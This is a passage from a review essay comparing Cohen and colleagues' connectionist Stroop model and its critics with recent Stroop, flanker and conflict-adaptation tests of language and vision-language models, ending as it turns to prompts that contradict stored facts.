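Strength grows more slowly than practice for two reasons. Each adjustment depends on the remaining error, which shrinks as the network improves. And once a unit's activation is close to 0 or 1, a stronger connection hardly changes it. When Cohen and colleagues trained the network on colour naming for 100,000 passes, its response times followed a power law, as people's do: RT = a + bN^(−c), where N is the number of training trials, a is the response time approached as N grows, and b and c are constants. The law held only because the first layer of weights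 was already useful before training. When the network had to learn both layers from scratch, it improved slowly for a long time, then rapidly, and only after that followed the power law.

The researchers chose the ten-to-one ratio rather than measuring it, and ratios from 5:1 to 20:1 gave similar results when they adjusted other settings to match. In *A PDP Approach to Set Size Effects Within the Stroop Task*, Cohen, Usher and McClelland (1998) acknowledge that there were no direct data on how much more people practise reading than naming colours, and that they treated the ratio, which they give as 5:1, as a free parameter. The model therefore shows that unequal practice could produce the Stroop effect, but not that people's practice differs by the amount the model needs.

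Cohen and colleagues (1990) note that consistency matters as well as frequency. The letters R-E-D almost always stand for the same word, while the colour red is also associated with heat, embarrassment and "stop". The more consistently a stimulus leads to one response, the stronger the connections between them become. Frequency and consistency usually both favour reading, so the ordinary Stroop task can't separate their effects.

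### A conflict trial in numbers

Suppose the task is to name the ink, and the word GREEN appears in red ink. Attention cancels the biases in the colour pathway. The pathway's two intermediate units have net inputs of +2.20 and −2.20, which give activations of 0.90 and 0.10. The output weight is 1.3, so the pathway adds 1.3 × (0.90 − 0.10) = 1.04 to the "red" response and subtracts the same amount from "green".

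The word pathway receives no attention. The intermediate unit that GREEN excites has a net input of 2.63 − 4 = −1.37 and an activation of 0.20. The other unit has a net input of −6.63 and an activation close to zero. With an output weight of 2.5, the pathway adds 2.5 × 0.20 = 0.50 to "green" and subtracts the same amount from "red".

The totals are:

- "red": 1.04 − 0.50 = 0.54, an activation of 0.63
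- "green": 0.50 − 1.04 = −0.54, an activation of 0.37

The correct response wins, but slowly, because its counter gains about 0.1 × (0.63 − 0.37) = 0.026 per cycle and takes about 38 cycles to reach 1.0. Without the word, the "red" response would have a net input of 1.04, and its counter would take only about 21 cycles.

The table extends this calculation to the other conditions. It leaves out noise and the time activations take to build up, so the cycle counts are rough. *Learning and Automaticity* (McAuley and Wiles, 1998) lists the human times, which come from an experiment by Dunbar and MacLeod. The interference in that experiment was about twice the usual 100 ms.

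| Task | Trial | Net input to the right response | Estimated cycles | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the ink | Control | 1.04 | 21 | 650 ms |
| Name the ink | Incongruent | 0.54 | 38 | 860 ms |
| Name the ink | Congruent | 1.54 | 15 | 570 ms |
| Read the word | Control | 2.16 | 13 | 450 ms |
| Read the word | Incongruent | 1.98 | 13 | 460 ms |
| Read the word | Congruent | 2.35 | 12 | 445 ms |

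This rough version reproduces the main human results. Reading is faster than colour naming, and the colour barely affects reading. A word changes the net input by 0.50 in either direction, but a conflicting word slows colour naming by about 17 cycles, while a matching word speeds it up by only about 6. Cohen and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to the logistic curve, which flattens as the net input grows, so a reduction changes the activation more than an equal increase does. In this estimate, the fixed threshold widens the gap, because the same loss of speed adds more time when the counter is already slow.

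Attention lets the weaker pathway win. With the same numbers but no attention to either pathway, the word would contribute 0.50 and the colour only 0.18 (an activation of 0.14 times a weight of 1.3), so the network would read the word. With full attention to both, the word would still win, by 2.16 to 1.04. The colour wins only when it has attention and the word doesn't. On these weights, the colour-naming unit has to be about one-third active for the two pathways to tie.

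Interference remains because a bias of −4 weakens the word pathway without shutting it off. Cohen and colleagues used a bias of −4.9 for displays that showed the word and the colour in separate places, where people experience less interference. That would cut the word's contribution from 0.50 to about 0.23. The change is plausible, since separate objects are easier to ignore, but they chose its size to fit the data.

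The net input is the same kind of sum as the margin in a language model, but the Stroop model also explains where the terms come from. Training sets the strength of each pathway through its weights, and the task demand determines how much of that strength the pathway can use on a given trial.

### When practice reverses the roles

MacLeod and Dunbar tested the effect of practice directly in 1988. They taught people colour names for four unfamiliar shapes, so one shape might be called "blue" whatever its actual colour. The participants practised on white shapes for 20 days. On days 1, 5 and 20, they also saw the shapes in matching and conflicting colours, and named either the shape or the colour.

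After one day (72 trials per shape), naming a shape took over 100 ms longer than naming a colour. Conflicting colours slowed shape naming, but the shapes had no effect on colour naming. After five days (504 trials), each task interfered with the other. After 20 days (2,520 trials), shape naming was slightly faster than colour naming, and a conflicting shape slowed colour naming a lot, while colours had much less effect on shape naming than before.

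Colour naming therefore looked automatic on the first day and controlled on the last. The competing process had become stronger, while the participants had not become worse at naming colours.

Cohen and colleagues simulated the experiment by adding a third pathway, for shapes, to the trained network and giving it as many trials per shape as the participants had. The network reproduced the reversal: colour naming had been slow and suffered interference when competing with words, but the same pathway, with the same weights, was fast and caused interference when competing with the new shapes. Whether a pathway wins or interferes therefore depends on its strength relative to the competing pathway, not only on its absolute strength.

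At first, the network named shapes much more slowly than people did. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people begin with deliberate strategies, such as remembering that "orange" is the shape that looks like Florida. When they added a slower, indirect pathway to represent these strategies, the network's response times matched people's well. As the direct pathway grew stronger, the network relied less on the indirect one.

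The other difference is harder to explain. On day 5, when the tasks were about equally strong, people showed substantial interference in both directions, but the network showed little. This is because, in the worked example, a competing pathway with the same weights as the colour pathway would contribute only 0.18 without attention, compared with 1.04 for the attended pathway. It would cause a delay of about 4 cycles, whereas a word causes a delay of 17. The human result also couldn't be an average over people or stimuli with interference in opposite directions. That average would be smaller than the interference on days 1 and 20, but the interference on day 5 was about as large.

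### Adding more colours

The network has only two colours, while most experiments use more. In 1998, Kanne, Balota, Spieler and Faust varied the number of colours from two to four. As the number grew, people's colour-naming times increased more than their reading times, but larger versions of the network showed the opposite pattern.

Cohen and colleagues replied that Kanne's group had left out part of the theory. The group had trained a separate network for each number of colours, whereas a person presumably uses one network and directs attention to the colours in the experiment. In the larger networks, the response units also no longer rested on the steep part of the logistic curve, where attention is supposed to put them. Cohen and colleagues therefore took the weights of the four-colour network and adjusted the biases of the response units. Colour naming on control trials now slowed from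 32.5 cycles with two colours to 37.4 with four, and reading slowed from 24.2 to 27.2.

This corrected the direction of the effect but not its size. Colour naming still slowed too little, reading perhaps slowed too much, and matching words helped more than they do in people. The correction also needed a different bias for each task and each number of colours. Cohen and colleagues justify the biases with their principle that attention puts relevant units on the steep part of the curve, but the model doesn't explain how people would find the right values.

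They also acknowledge a basic limitation in the network's design. An input that supports one response also counts against the others at the next level, which works for two opposite answers but can fail with more. Suppose three smudged letters could be R or P, E or F, and D or B. RED is the only word that fits, but each possible letter excites the words that contain it and inhibits the others by the same amount, so no word gains any net support. Later versions let the units within a layer inhibit one another instead, and RED then wins because it has support in all three positions. As of 1998, these versions did not include learning, so they could not explain how practice builds pathway strength.

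### Timing, and whether colour naming takes an extra step

Roelofs's main objection is that the network gets the effect of timing wrong. Glaser and Glaser found 72 ms of interference when the word and the colour appeared together, 45 ms when the word came 100 ms early, and 25 ms when it came 400 ms early. In the 1990 network, giving the word a longer head start produces more interference, up to about 150 ms, because the word's activation has more time to build up.

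Cohen and colleagues noticed this mismatch and suggested that people may habituate to a word shown early. Roelofs tested the idea with 24 Dutch speakers, who saw each kind of trial 30 times at each timing. Interference was 27 ms when the word appeared 400 ms before the colour and 91 ms when they appeared together, and repetition did not reduce it at either timing. This is good evidence against habituation over the course of an experiment, but it doesn't rule out habituation within a trial, with the response to the word fading in the 400 ms before the colour appears.

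Another problem arises when both stimuli are the same kind, as when a participant sees two patches of colour and has to name one. Both patches use the colour pathway, so attention to that pathway can't separate them. If each patch had its own pathway, the two pathways would be about equally strong and the network would predict little interference, but people show ordinary Stroop interference in this task.

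Roelofs also doubts that practice explains why reading is faster than colour naming. In 1932, Ligon tested hundreds of schoolchildren aged 6 to 16. Older children were faster at both tasks, but the gap between the tasks stayed at about 286 ms, even though these children had been reading for years. In an earlier study by Brown, colour naming was still 131 ms slower than reading after ten days of practice. Roelofs concludes that colour naming is slower because people have to identify the colour as a concept before they can find its name, whereas a written word leads to its sound more directly.

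WEAVER++, Roelofs's own model of speech production, includes this step and chooses words by explicit rules. One rule marks the concept of the ink colour as the goal. Another selects a word only if it belongs to the marked concept and is active enough. When the ink is red, the word GREEN fails this check and can't be selected. It still causes a delay, because the time needed to select "red" depends on how active "red" is compared with all the other words. The model reproduces sixteen sets of classic results, although to match the timing data Roelofs had to add a process in which people anticipate their response.

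In WEAVER++, the instruction determines which response is allowed, and competition only delays it. In the 1990 network, the instruction changes the strength of the competitors, and a strong enough word could still control the response. The human timing data favour WEAVER++, but the two accounts are hard to tell apart with ordinary Stroop tasks because both predict a slow, correct answer.

The two sides agree more about practice. Cohen and colleagues accepted in 1998 that colour naming might need an extra stage, but argued that relative strength would still be the critical factor. Roelofs accepts that training can reverse interference when the two tasks have the same architecture, as with shapes and colours. The evidence for pathway strength is therefore strongest where researchers controlled the amount of practice. Practice is only one possible reason for the difference between reading and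 colour naming.

Two other accounts also have trouble explaining the effects of timing. In 1990, Phaf and colleagues built a network that settles into a stable state for one response, so the response to a conflicting word has to be displaced. It predicts the same interference however early the word appears. In Logan's 1988 instance theory, people store every past encounter with a stimulus, and the first memory they retrieve controls the response. Cohen and colleagues point out that colours should then interfere with reading if they appear far enough ahead of the word.

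### Interference as the price of speed

*How the Stroop Effect Arises from Optimal Response Times* (Prabhakaran, Grasemann and colleagues, 2025) objects that strength-based models build the effect in by hand and don't explain why it exists. Its own model has one map for the meanings of 16 colours and another for the sounds of their Spanish names, with similar items close together on each. Units on each map excite their neighbours and inhibit more distant units until the activity concentrates on one answer. The colour reaches the sound map through learned connections, while the written word activates that map directly.

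The researchers varied how strongly the word activated the map. A stronger word signal made the model faster overall but caused more errors on incongruent trials. They chose the strength that best balanced speed and accuracy, and a Stroop effect remained. The model named the colour correctly on 100% of congruent trials, 87.5% of trials without a word and 83% of incongruent trials. They conclude that interference is a drawback of a system that otherwise benefits from using the word.

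This is a plausible reason why people don't learn to ignore the word. But the pattern of response times doesn't match the human one. Compared with trials without a word, a matching word shortened responses by about 36 steps and a conflicting word lengthened them by only about 19, while in people interference is larger than facilitation. The strength of the word signal also still affects the outcome. The simulations covered only colour naming, so they can't explain why colours don't interfere with reading.

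### What sets the level of attention

In the 1990 network, the researchers switched on the right task demand unit themselves. In 2001, Botvinick and colleagues proposed that the brain adjusts attention by monitoring conflict between possible responses. *Item-Specific Adaptation and the Conflict-Monitoring Hypothesis* (Blais, Robidoux and colleagues, 2007) describes how this works in a network with colour and word pathways. Conflict is high when several responses are active at once. For two responses that inhibit each other, the measure of conflict is the product of their activations. In the worked example, this is 0.63 × 0.37 = 0.23 on the incongruent trial and 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.15 on the congruent one.

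After each trial, the model updates the strength of the task signal:

new control = m × old control + (1 − m) × rescaled conflict

The larger m is, the more weight earlier trials have relative to the last one. Attention to the colour therefore strengthens when conflict is frequent and weakens when it is rare. This explains why the Stroop effect is larger when most trials are congruent. On the rare incongruent trials, attention to the colour is low, so the word has more influence.

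Jacoby, Lindsay and Hessels reported a result in 2003 that this model can't explain. The colour word matched its ink in half of all trials, but some words usually matched and others usually conflicted. The Stroop effect was larger for the words that usually matched. A signal that raises or lowers attention for the whole colour pathway can't produce this difference, because the participant doesn't know which kind of word will come next.

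Blais and colleagues compared two versions of the model on 1,000 simulated lists of trials. In one version, conflict changed the attention signal to the whole colour pathway, while in the other it changed only the signal to the colour that had just appeared. The table shows the Stroop effect, measured as how many more cycles the model took on incongruent trials than on congruent ones.

| What conflict adjusts | Items that usually conflict | Items that usually match |
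|---|---|---|
| The whole colour pathway | 163.5 | 164.2 |
| One colour at a time | 161.3 | 191.5 |

The version that adjusted one colour at a time also produced the effect of mostly congruent trials overall, about as strongly as the other version did. But people usually show a smaller Stroop effect just after an incongruent trial, and some of this reduction remains even when the stimulus changes. This version can't explain the remaining reduction, because adjusting one colour doesn't affect the next trial if that trial shows a different colour. In preliminary simulations, a combination of the two versions reproduced all three results, so attention may work at both levels. Jacoby's analyses suggest that people adjust the word's influence, whereas both versions adjust the colour pathway.

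Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, asked why a system would have separate habits and controls at all. Their answer is that the division lets it describe its own behaviour more compactly. They trained two neural networks together, one for habits and one for control, to maximise

expected reward − λ × (complexity of the habit network + departure of the control network from the habits)

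where λ sets the importance of the two costs. The cheapest solution is for the habit network to learn simple, frequent behaviour and for the control network to depart from it only when the reward justifies the cost.

On the Stroop task, the habit network learned to respond to the word and ignore both the ink colour and the instruction. The control network used the instruction, and it differed most from the habit network on incongruent colour-naming trials, which were also the slowest. Both networks received the same inputs, and nobody had assigned them these roles. The model also reproduced the reversal between shape and colour naming.

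In another test, the researchers trained the model only on stimuli with no competing word or colour. When it then had to name the colour on incongruent trials for the first time, it was right on the vast majority but still showed interference. The 1990 network could also handle conflicts it had never seen, but it relied on a task signal that its designers had wired in, whereas this model had learned how to use the instruction.

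In the 1990 network, the word adds activation directly to the response units. In the newer model, the control network alone chooses the action, and habit influences that choice because training penalises the network for departing from habit. With the control network removed, the model therefore follows the habit and ignores the instruction. Moskovitz and colleagues showed this in a navigation task, where the model went to the more frequent goal even when the instruction named the other one.

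## Stroop-style tests of language and vision-language models

In the 1990 network, interference depends on how strong the competing pathway and the task signal are. If language models work similarly, stronger habits should cause more interference, and clearer instructions should reduce it.

### Giving a familiar word a new meaning

Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, tested prompts in which a definition conflicts with a word's usual meaning. One prompt states that a document's glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", then asks for a word related to "doctor" according to that glossary. The correct answer is "forest", but the usual meaning of "doctor" favors "hospital". A matched control prompt replaces "doctor" in both the definition and the question with a word that has only weak associations, such as "class". The two possible answers stay the same, so the comparison isolates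 the effect of the familiar word.

Wang measured the margin of "forest" over "hospital" in both prompts and defined interference as the control margin, averaged over six neutral words, minus the conflict margin. In Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small Google model, the margin was 16.64 nats in the control and 8.03 nats in conflict, so interference was 8.61 nats. In conflict, "forest" was still about 3,000 times as probable as "hospital", so a test that recorded only which answer was more probable would have missed the interference.

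The full set contained 176 words, each in four prompt wordings. Wang tested eleven models with one to nine billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families. Mean interference was positive in every model, ranging from 1.31 nats in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to 2.71 in Qwen2.5-7B, so the doctor example is unusually strong. The mean was also positive for each of the four kinds of redefinition.

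Wang measured the strength of each habit by giving the models a prompt without a definition, such as "a word related to doctor is", and recording how much they preferred the familiar rival to the new meaning. The last column of the table shows how much interference increased with each additional nat of this preference.

| Kind of redefinition | Example | Familiar rival | Mean interference (nats) | Increase per nat of preference |
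|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | "small" means "big" | "tiny" | 1.16 | 0.026 |
| Arbitrary | "apple" means "river" | "fruit" | 3.97 | 0.202 |
| Different sense or entity | "jaguar" means "car" | "animal" | 2.66 | 0.150 |
| Technical term | "thread" means "process" | "sewing" | 2.54 | 0.185 |

Across all items, each additional nat of preference was associated with 0.114 nats more interference, after controlling for word frequency, tokenisation, prompt wording, model size and other differences. The figure would be 1 if models carried their whole preference into the new context, so the definition seems to remove most but not all of the habit's influence. The remaining effect is still large enough to matter, because preferences ranged over more than 20 nats, and in a simpler analysis without controls, that range corresponded to about 1.7 nats of interference.

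The prediction about habit strength therefore holds for three of the four kinds. For opposites, the increase was too small to distinguish from zero, which is awkward because Wang regards them as the closest match to the Stroop task. The wording of the prompts may have affected this result, since those for opposites asked for "a synonym of" the word, while the others asked for "a word related to" it. "Small" may also already be associated with "big", so that the old association supports both the new answer and its rival.

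The evidence is also correlational. Wang compared words that already had strong or weak associations, and did not train a model to strengthen any association. Words with strong associations may differ from the others in ways that the controls did not account for.

Larger models and instruction-tuned models (those further trained to follow instructions) showed less interference overall, but Wang's results for individual models suggest that the two factors interact. Without instruction tuning, the larger model in each family showed more interference than the smaller one (2.71 against 2.31 nats in Qwen, and 2.33 against 1.67 in Gemma). With tuning, the larger model showed less (1.72 against 2.58 in Qwen, and 1.31 against 2.56 in Gemma). This pattern is consistent with larger models having stronger word associations but also responding more strongly to instructions after tuning, though two families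 are too few to establish this.

### Why weakening the familiar answer is not enough

Wang also used activation patching to test which internal states could restore the lost margin. The experiment covered only opposites, in five models with one to two billion parameters. Wang copied states from the control run into the conflict run at three positions: the word that the prompt defines, its new meaning in the definition, and the word in the question. A recovery of 0 means the patch did not change the margin, and 1 means it restored the margin to its control value.

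Copying the states at the defined word, its new meaning and the question word gave an average recovery between 0.92 and 1.06 in each model. Copying only the states at the defined word and the question word gave 0.59 to 0.89 at the same layer, although the two prompts differ only at these positions. The new meaning is the same word in both prompts, so its state can differ only in information the model added from the preceding text, which accounts for the rest of the recovery.

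Wang then kept the patches at the defined word and the question word, but took the state at the new meaning from a different item. Recovery fell in all 142 cases, and its average was below zero in every model. The changes in the two logits, shown in the table for Gemma-2-2B, explain why.

| Source of the state at the new meaning | New meaning's logit | Familiar rival's logit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
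| Same item | +0.17 | −3.72 | +3.89 |
| Different item | −8.04 | −6.02 | −2.03 |

The patch from a different item weakened the familiar answer more than the matching patch did, but it weakened the new meaning even more, so the margin shrank. Suppressing a habitual answer can therefore fail if the correct answer weakens too. Similarly, in the 1990 network, withholding attention from the word is not enough for the colour to determine the response.

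Part of this result has a simpler explanation. The other item usually had a different new meaning, so patching in its state may have supplied the wrong word (for example, that "small" means "cold"), which would reduce support for "big". Wang suggests a test with two items that share a new meaning, which would show whether the link between the word and its definition also matters. Habit strength didn't predict interference for opposites, so the patching results can't explain why it did for the other kinds.

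### Stroop and flanker tasks in text

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 open-weight models on text versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared the results with published human data. In its Stroop task, a text label states the colour, and the model must report the label and ignore the colour word beside it.

| | Correct, congruent | Correct, incongruent | Gave the word instead, incongruent |
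|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 92.6% | 55.5% | 37.6% |
| People | 97.6% | 92.5% | 4.2% |

Conflict lowered the models' accuracy by 37 percentage points and people's by 5. In about 85% of their errors on incongruent trials, the models gave the word, so most of these errors were not random.

The difference from people was much smaller in the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters. Their accuracy fell by about 4 points more than people's on average, and only three of the nine had a larger drop than people. Across all the models, however, Hou and colleagues found no reliable relationship between size and Stroop interference.

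The models were also tested on the flanker task, in which a participant reports the direction of a central arrow and ignores its neighbours. Across all models, conflict between the central arrow and its neighbours raised the error rate by 12.5 points, compared with 5.9 in people, but this difference was not reliable. Only 18 of the models did clearly better than chance when the arrows agreed, and in those 18, conflict raised errors by about 32 points more than in people. The other models lowered the average effect, because a model that guesses is wrong about equally often with and without conflict.

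de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, also found that models did worse than people on a flanker task. They tested six models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using letters instead of arrows. The model had to say "yes" if the middle letter was C and "no" if it was B, so the string C C C B C C C required a "no". The models also did worse than people at sorting cards by a rule that changed without warning. Yet they could repeat 50 digits almost perfectly, while people manage about seven. The researchers suggest that the models' weakness is in controlling automatic responses and adapting to change, since they could hold the information without difficulty.

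A low score can also mean that a model is doing the wrong task. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) examined the n-back task, in which the participant says whether each letter matches the one n steps earlier. Weak models made errors consistent with a different value of n, even after detailed instructions and demonstrations. Intermediate models, including GPT-3.5, tended to start with the correct value and drift to another. The best models reached about 90% accuracy even at eight steps, so the weaker models' errors did not necessarily reflect limited memory.

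In a Stroop test, a model that takes the instruction to mean "read the word" will get every congruent trial right and every incongruent trial wrong, which looks like extreme interference. Hou and colleagues checked accuracy on congruent trials and found that 51 of their 54 models did better than chance, but they acknowledge that a model can pass this check by reading the words.

*A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (2026) first checks whether a model gave a valid answer, then measures interference only among the valid answers. This removes malformed answers as a source of error, but it can't detect a well-formed answer to the wrong question. In the tasks, models sort words into categories whose pairing either fits or reverses a stereotype, such as the association of men with careers. In the career task, Claude Sonnet 4 was 8.6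 points less likely to answer correctly when the pairing reversed the stereotype. The difference was 1.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5 showed little sign of one. All three models date from 2025.

Task length also matters. *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* (Patel, Wang and Fan, 2025) tested models on lists of colour words and found that performance broke down as the lists grew. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 91% on very short lists to 15% on lists of 40 words, according to Neuroscience News. Patel and colleagues conclude that transformers lack executive control. The habit of reading is no stronger at the fortieth word than at the first, so habit strength alone can't explain the decline. In the 1990 model, the decline would require the task signal to weaken as the list goes on, much as some models drifted to another task in the n-back study. Long lists also make it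 harder to keep one's place, which is a separate problem.

### Words against ink colours in images

Vision-language models process images as well as text, so researchers can show them words in real ink colours. For *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) made 100 images by pairing each of ten colour words with each of ten ink colours. They first tested CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption matches an image. For each image, CLIP chose one of ten captions about the word, such as "The text says red", and separately one of ten about the ink.

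CLIP made no errors on congruent images. On incongruent ones, it chose the right word 97.8% of the time but the right ink colour only 20% of the time. SigLIP-2, a similar model from Google, scored 100% for words and 5.6% for colours. When the letters were unreadable because they were the same colour as the background, CLIP always chose the right colour, so it could recognise colours when no word interfered.

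This effect doesn't seem to depend on associations with particular colour words. Teker and colleagues also showed CLIP the invented word "zarp" in each ink colour and added "zarp" to the list of possible colours. CLIP chose "zarp" every time. It can't have learned to link this word to a colour in training, so it seems to match any readable text in an image to the same text in a caption. This general tendency differs from the word-specific associations that Wang measured.

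The researchers also estimated how strongly CLIP represents each word and each ink colour. The vectors for words were about twice as long as those for colours (6.36 against 2.99 on average) and more distinct from one another. They then edited the vectors of whole images by subtracting the old word's vector and adding a new one's. The edited image always matched the new word's caption better than the old word's. Similar edits to the ink colour succeeded only 37% of the time.

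This comes fairly close to measuring the strength of two competing pathways. Longer vectors also produce larger edits, so the difference in length directly explains some of the difference in success. But doubling the size of the colour edits did not make them reliable, which suggests that the overlap between the colour vectors also matters.

The evidence from models that write answers is harder to interpret. Teker and colleagues asked several of them "What color is the word in this image?" LLaVA named only the ink colour on 54% of incongruent images, while Kosmos-2 never did. The researchers deliberately chose a question that could refer to either the ink or the colour that the word names. A model that answers "blue" when BLUE appears in red ink may have interpreted the question the second way.

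They used more specific instructions with Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct. One long instruction told the model to ignore the written word and name only the ink colour, and accuracy on incongruent images was 31%. A shorter question that did not mention the word raised it to 60%. Across nine short variants, accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%:

- "What is the color of the letters in this picture?": 97%
- "Identify only the color of the ink used in the image": 88%
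- "State the ink color of the letters": 37%
- "Ink color only": 24%

The wording of the task has a large effect on which answer the model gives. Teker and colleagues conclude that the clearest and most specific prompts worked best. But "Ink color only" worked worst, though it would be clear to a person. An explicit instruction to ignore the word also did badly. The researchers suggest that mentioning the word may draw the model's attention to it. That can't explain the low score for "Ink color only", which doesn't mention the word. The results support the idea that the task signal matters, but they don't show that instructions that are clearer to people give the model a stronger signal.

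Teker and colleagues also suggest that scale and instruction tuning reduce the conflict, but their comparison does not isolate scale. Qwen2-VL has about seven billion parameters, as do LLaVA and InstructBLIP, and the paper lists BLIP-2 at about thirteen billion. They leave comparing different sizes within one model family to future work.

### Conflict on one trial and control on the next

If conflict strengthens the task signal, a model should handle a conflict better when it has just faced another. Hu (2025), in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, tested this by showing 13 models images with two coloured words and asking them to name both ink colours in order. The second word never shared a colour or a meaning with the first, so the models could not benefit from repeating an answer.

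In 12 of the 13 models, the right answer for an incongruent second word was more probable if the first word had also been incongruent. The exception was Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which was right in every condition and had little room to improve.

The benefit of an incongruent first word fits Botvinick's proposal that conflict increases attention to the task, but Hu gives another possible explanation. If the first word is RED in blue ink, the answer "blue" shows that the task is to name the ink, whereas if the word is RED in red ink, the answer "red" fits both reading and colour naming. An incongruent first word may help by clarifying the task, without any mechanism that detects conflict. Both explanations are consistent with the prediction that a stronger task signal reduces interference.

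Hu then analyzed InternVL 3.5 4B with transcoders, networks that break a layer's activity into separate features. A group of features in layers 24 and 25 was more active on an incongruent second word when the first word had also been incongruent. The table shows the errors on incongruent second words before and after Hu set these features to zero.

| First word | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|
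| Congruent | 17.5% | 59.2% |
| Incongruent | 2.5% | 20.8% |

Removing the features had little effect when the second word was congruent. Moskovitz and colleagues mention a similar pattern in people with damage to the prefrontal cortex, which is thought to represent the current task. The damage causes particular difficulty with incongruent colour naming.

The safest conclusion is that the features help the model carry out the instruction when it cannot succeed by reading the word. The results do not establish that the features detect or resolve conflict. A model can answer a congruent trial correctly by reading the word, so the same pattern would appear if removing the features had damaged its ability to name colours in general. Testing the model on coloured rows of Xs, which contain no word to read, would help separate these possibilities. The features were also active in many unrelated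 contexts and had no clear meaning, and after Hu removed them, the model sometimes wrote "ink" in place of the second colour. Hu also took the transcoders from InternVL's base language model, which has different weights from InternVL.

### Larger models and longer reasoning

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of model size more directly in *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*. They tested 47 vision-language models on 4,410 problems, including Stroop and flanker tasks and photographs with misleading labels. The open models ranged from 1 billion to 110 billion parameters. Some problems were "squared" versions, which add a second conflict to the first.

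On the ordinary versions, average accuracy fell from 85% on congruent trials to 57% on incongruent ones. In the classic Stroop and flanker tasks, the drop occurred mainly in the smaller models, while the larger ones did about equally well on both kinds of trial.

On the squared versions, average accuracy fell from 63% to 30%. Small models performed at chance whether or not the information conflicted. Larger models were above chance on congruent trials but below it on incongruent ones. Guessing would give a score near chance, so a score below chance is good evidence that the conflicting information pulled the models towards the wrong answer. A larger model can therefore show more interference than a smaller one, because misleading information can affect a model's answer only if the model is capable enough to process it.

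Wang and colleagues compare this with experiments in which people have to respond at a fixed time, treating the number of parameters in a model as the counterpart of processing time in people. In roughly the first 200 milliseconds, people can only guess. Over the next 200, conflicting information draws them towards the wrong response, and after that they increasingly overcome it.

The two curves have similar shapes, but the human curve follows the same process over time, while the model curve compares separate systems that differ in training data and design as well as size. Unlike people who have enough time, the models also did not fully recover on the hardest tasks. The study shows that larger models tend to handle ordinary conflicts better, but it does not show that additional computation is the cause.

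Written reasoning is more like extra time, because the same model does more computation before it answers. De Langis and colleagues tested two reasoning models with about eight billion parameters each. Reasoning improved their results on the flanker task but not on card sorting, and it was often very long even when the task was simple. TechRadar reports that GPT-5 in its Thinking mode could avoid errors on the long-list Stroop task by writing and running a program.

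Additional reasoning can therefore help without changing the balance between the original mechanisms. A program that looks up each colour avoids the need to suppress word reading. Written reasoning can also restate the colour or the instruction, so that the model answers from a prompt with less conflict. In the 1990 network, by contrast, more time only lets more evidence build up from the same two pathways.

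### Where the analogy breaks down

In a text-only Stroop task, the word and the colour label are both text, so the model reads both and has to select one. Unequal practice at reading and colour naming therefore can't directly explain why it selects the wrong one. This makes Hou and colleagues' result better evidence of difficulty in following an instruction than of competition between a strong reading pathway and a weak colour pathway. The researchers also did not test people on the text versions, so the difference between models and people may partly reflect the change of format.

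Most of these tests also have no counterpart to reaction time. In people, conflict usually delays a correct answer. Researchers can instead measure a model's accuracy or its margin, which is more sensitive, as the doctor example shows.

A language model uses the same number of layers for every token, however strong the conflict is, whereas the 1990 network can spend longer on difficult trials. If the network in the earlier worked example had to answer the incongruent trial after 21 cycles, the time it needs without a competing word, the counter for "red" would have reached only about 0.55 of its threshold on average, and random variation would more often put the wrong response ahead. So a fixed limit can turn a delay into an error. This may be one reason conflict reduces accuracy more in many models than in people, but none of these studies tests that explanation.

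### Which predictions researchers have tested

Wang's experiment is the best evidence that stronger habits cause more interference, although the relationship did not hold for opposites. The effects of prompt wording and Hu's experiment with consecutive conflicts are evidence that the task signal matters. No study varied the signal's strength in known steps, so it is unclear whether interference falls steadily as the signal gets stronger.

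CLIP and SigLIP-2 clearly show the asymmetry between words and colours that the 1990 model predicts. But when Wang and colleagues asked 43 models to read the word in some trials and name the colour in others, 37 did about equally well at both, and only four strongly favoured the word. The asymmetry was more common with photographs, where 35 of 47 models were better at reading a label on the image than at naming the object underneath. Equal accuracy does not necessarily mean that the pathways are equally strong, because a strong enough instruction could produce good results on both tasks.

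Evidence is weaker on whether conflict hurts performance more than agreement helps it. Testing this requires congruent, incongruent and neutral trials, and the test of CLIP comes closest to having all three. CLIP identified the ink colour correctly 100% of the time when the word matched, about 78% when the word's letters were scrambled and 20% when the word conflicted. Compared with scrambled words, conflicting words lowered accuracy by about 58 points and matching words raised it by about 22. The difference is in the same direction as in people, but accuracy can't rise above 100%, which limits the possible gain. Some scrambled words also still resembled colour names, such as "GRIV" for green, so they were not fully neutral.

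These studies did not test the effect of showing the word before the colour or the colour before the word, where the 1990 model had difficulty matching human results. Nor did they test that model's central claim, that practice creates the difference in strength. Unlike MacLeod and Dunbar's experiment with shapes, they used systems that were already trained, and the researchers did not control that training. A direct test would train a model on two competing responses in known proportions, then change the proportions to see whether the interference reverses.

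## Stored facts against statements in the prompt: the effects of frequency and context

Factual questions let researchers compare strongly and weakly learned answers, because researchers can estimate how often a fact occurs in a model's training text. A common test puts a false statement before a question, as in "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" The model can recall Warsaw, the memorised answer, or copy London, the in-context answer.

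As in the earlier Colosseum example, the task determines which mechanism is right. A model trained before the 2026 football World Cup final would have learned that Argentina's men are world champions, so a prompt reporting that Spain beat them should override its memory. But if someone puts a falsehood in the prompt to mislead the model, it should rely on what it has learned. *Task Matters* (2025) therefore argues that pushing models to rely more on the prompt helps with some tasks and harms others. The Poland prompt doesn't specify the task, so most experiments with it measure only which mechanism controls the output.

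### How often the country and the city occur in training text

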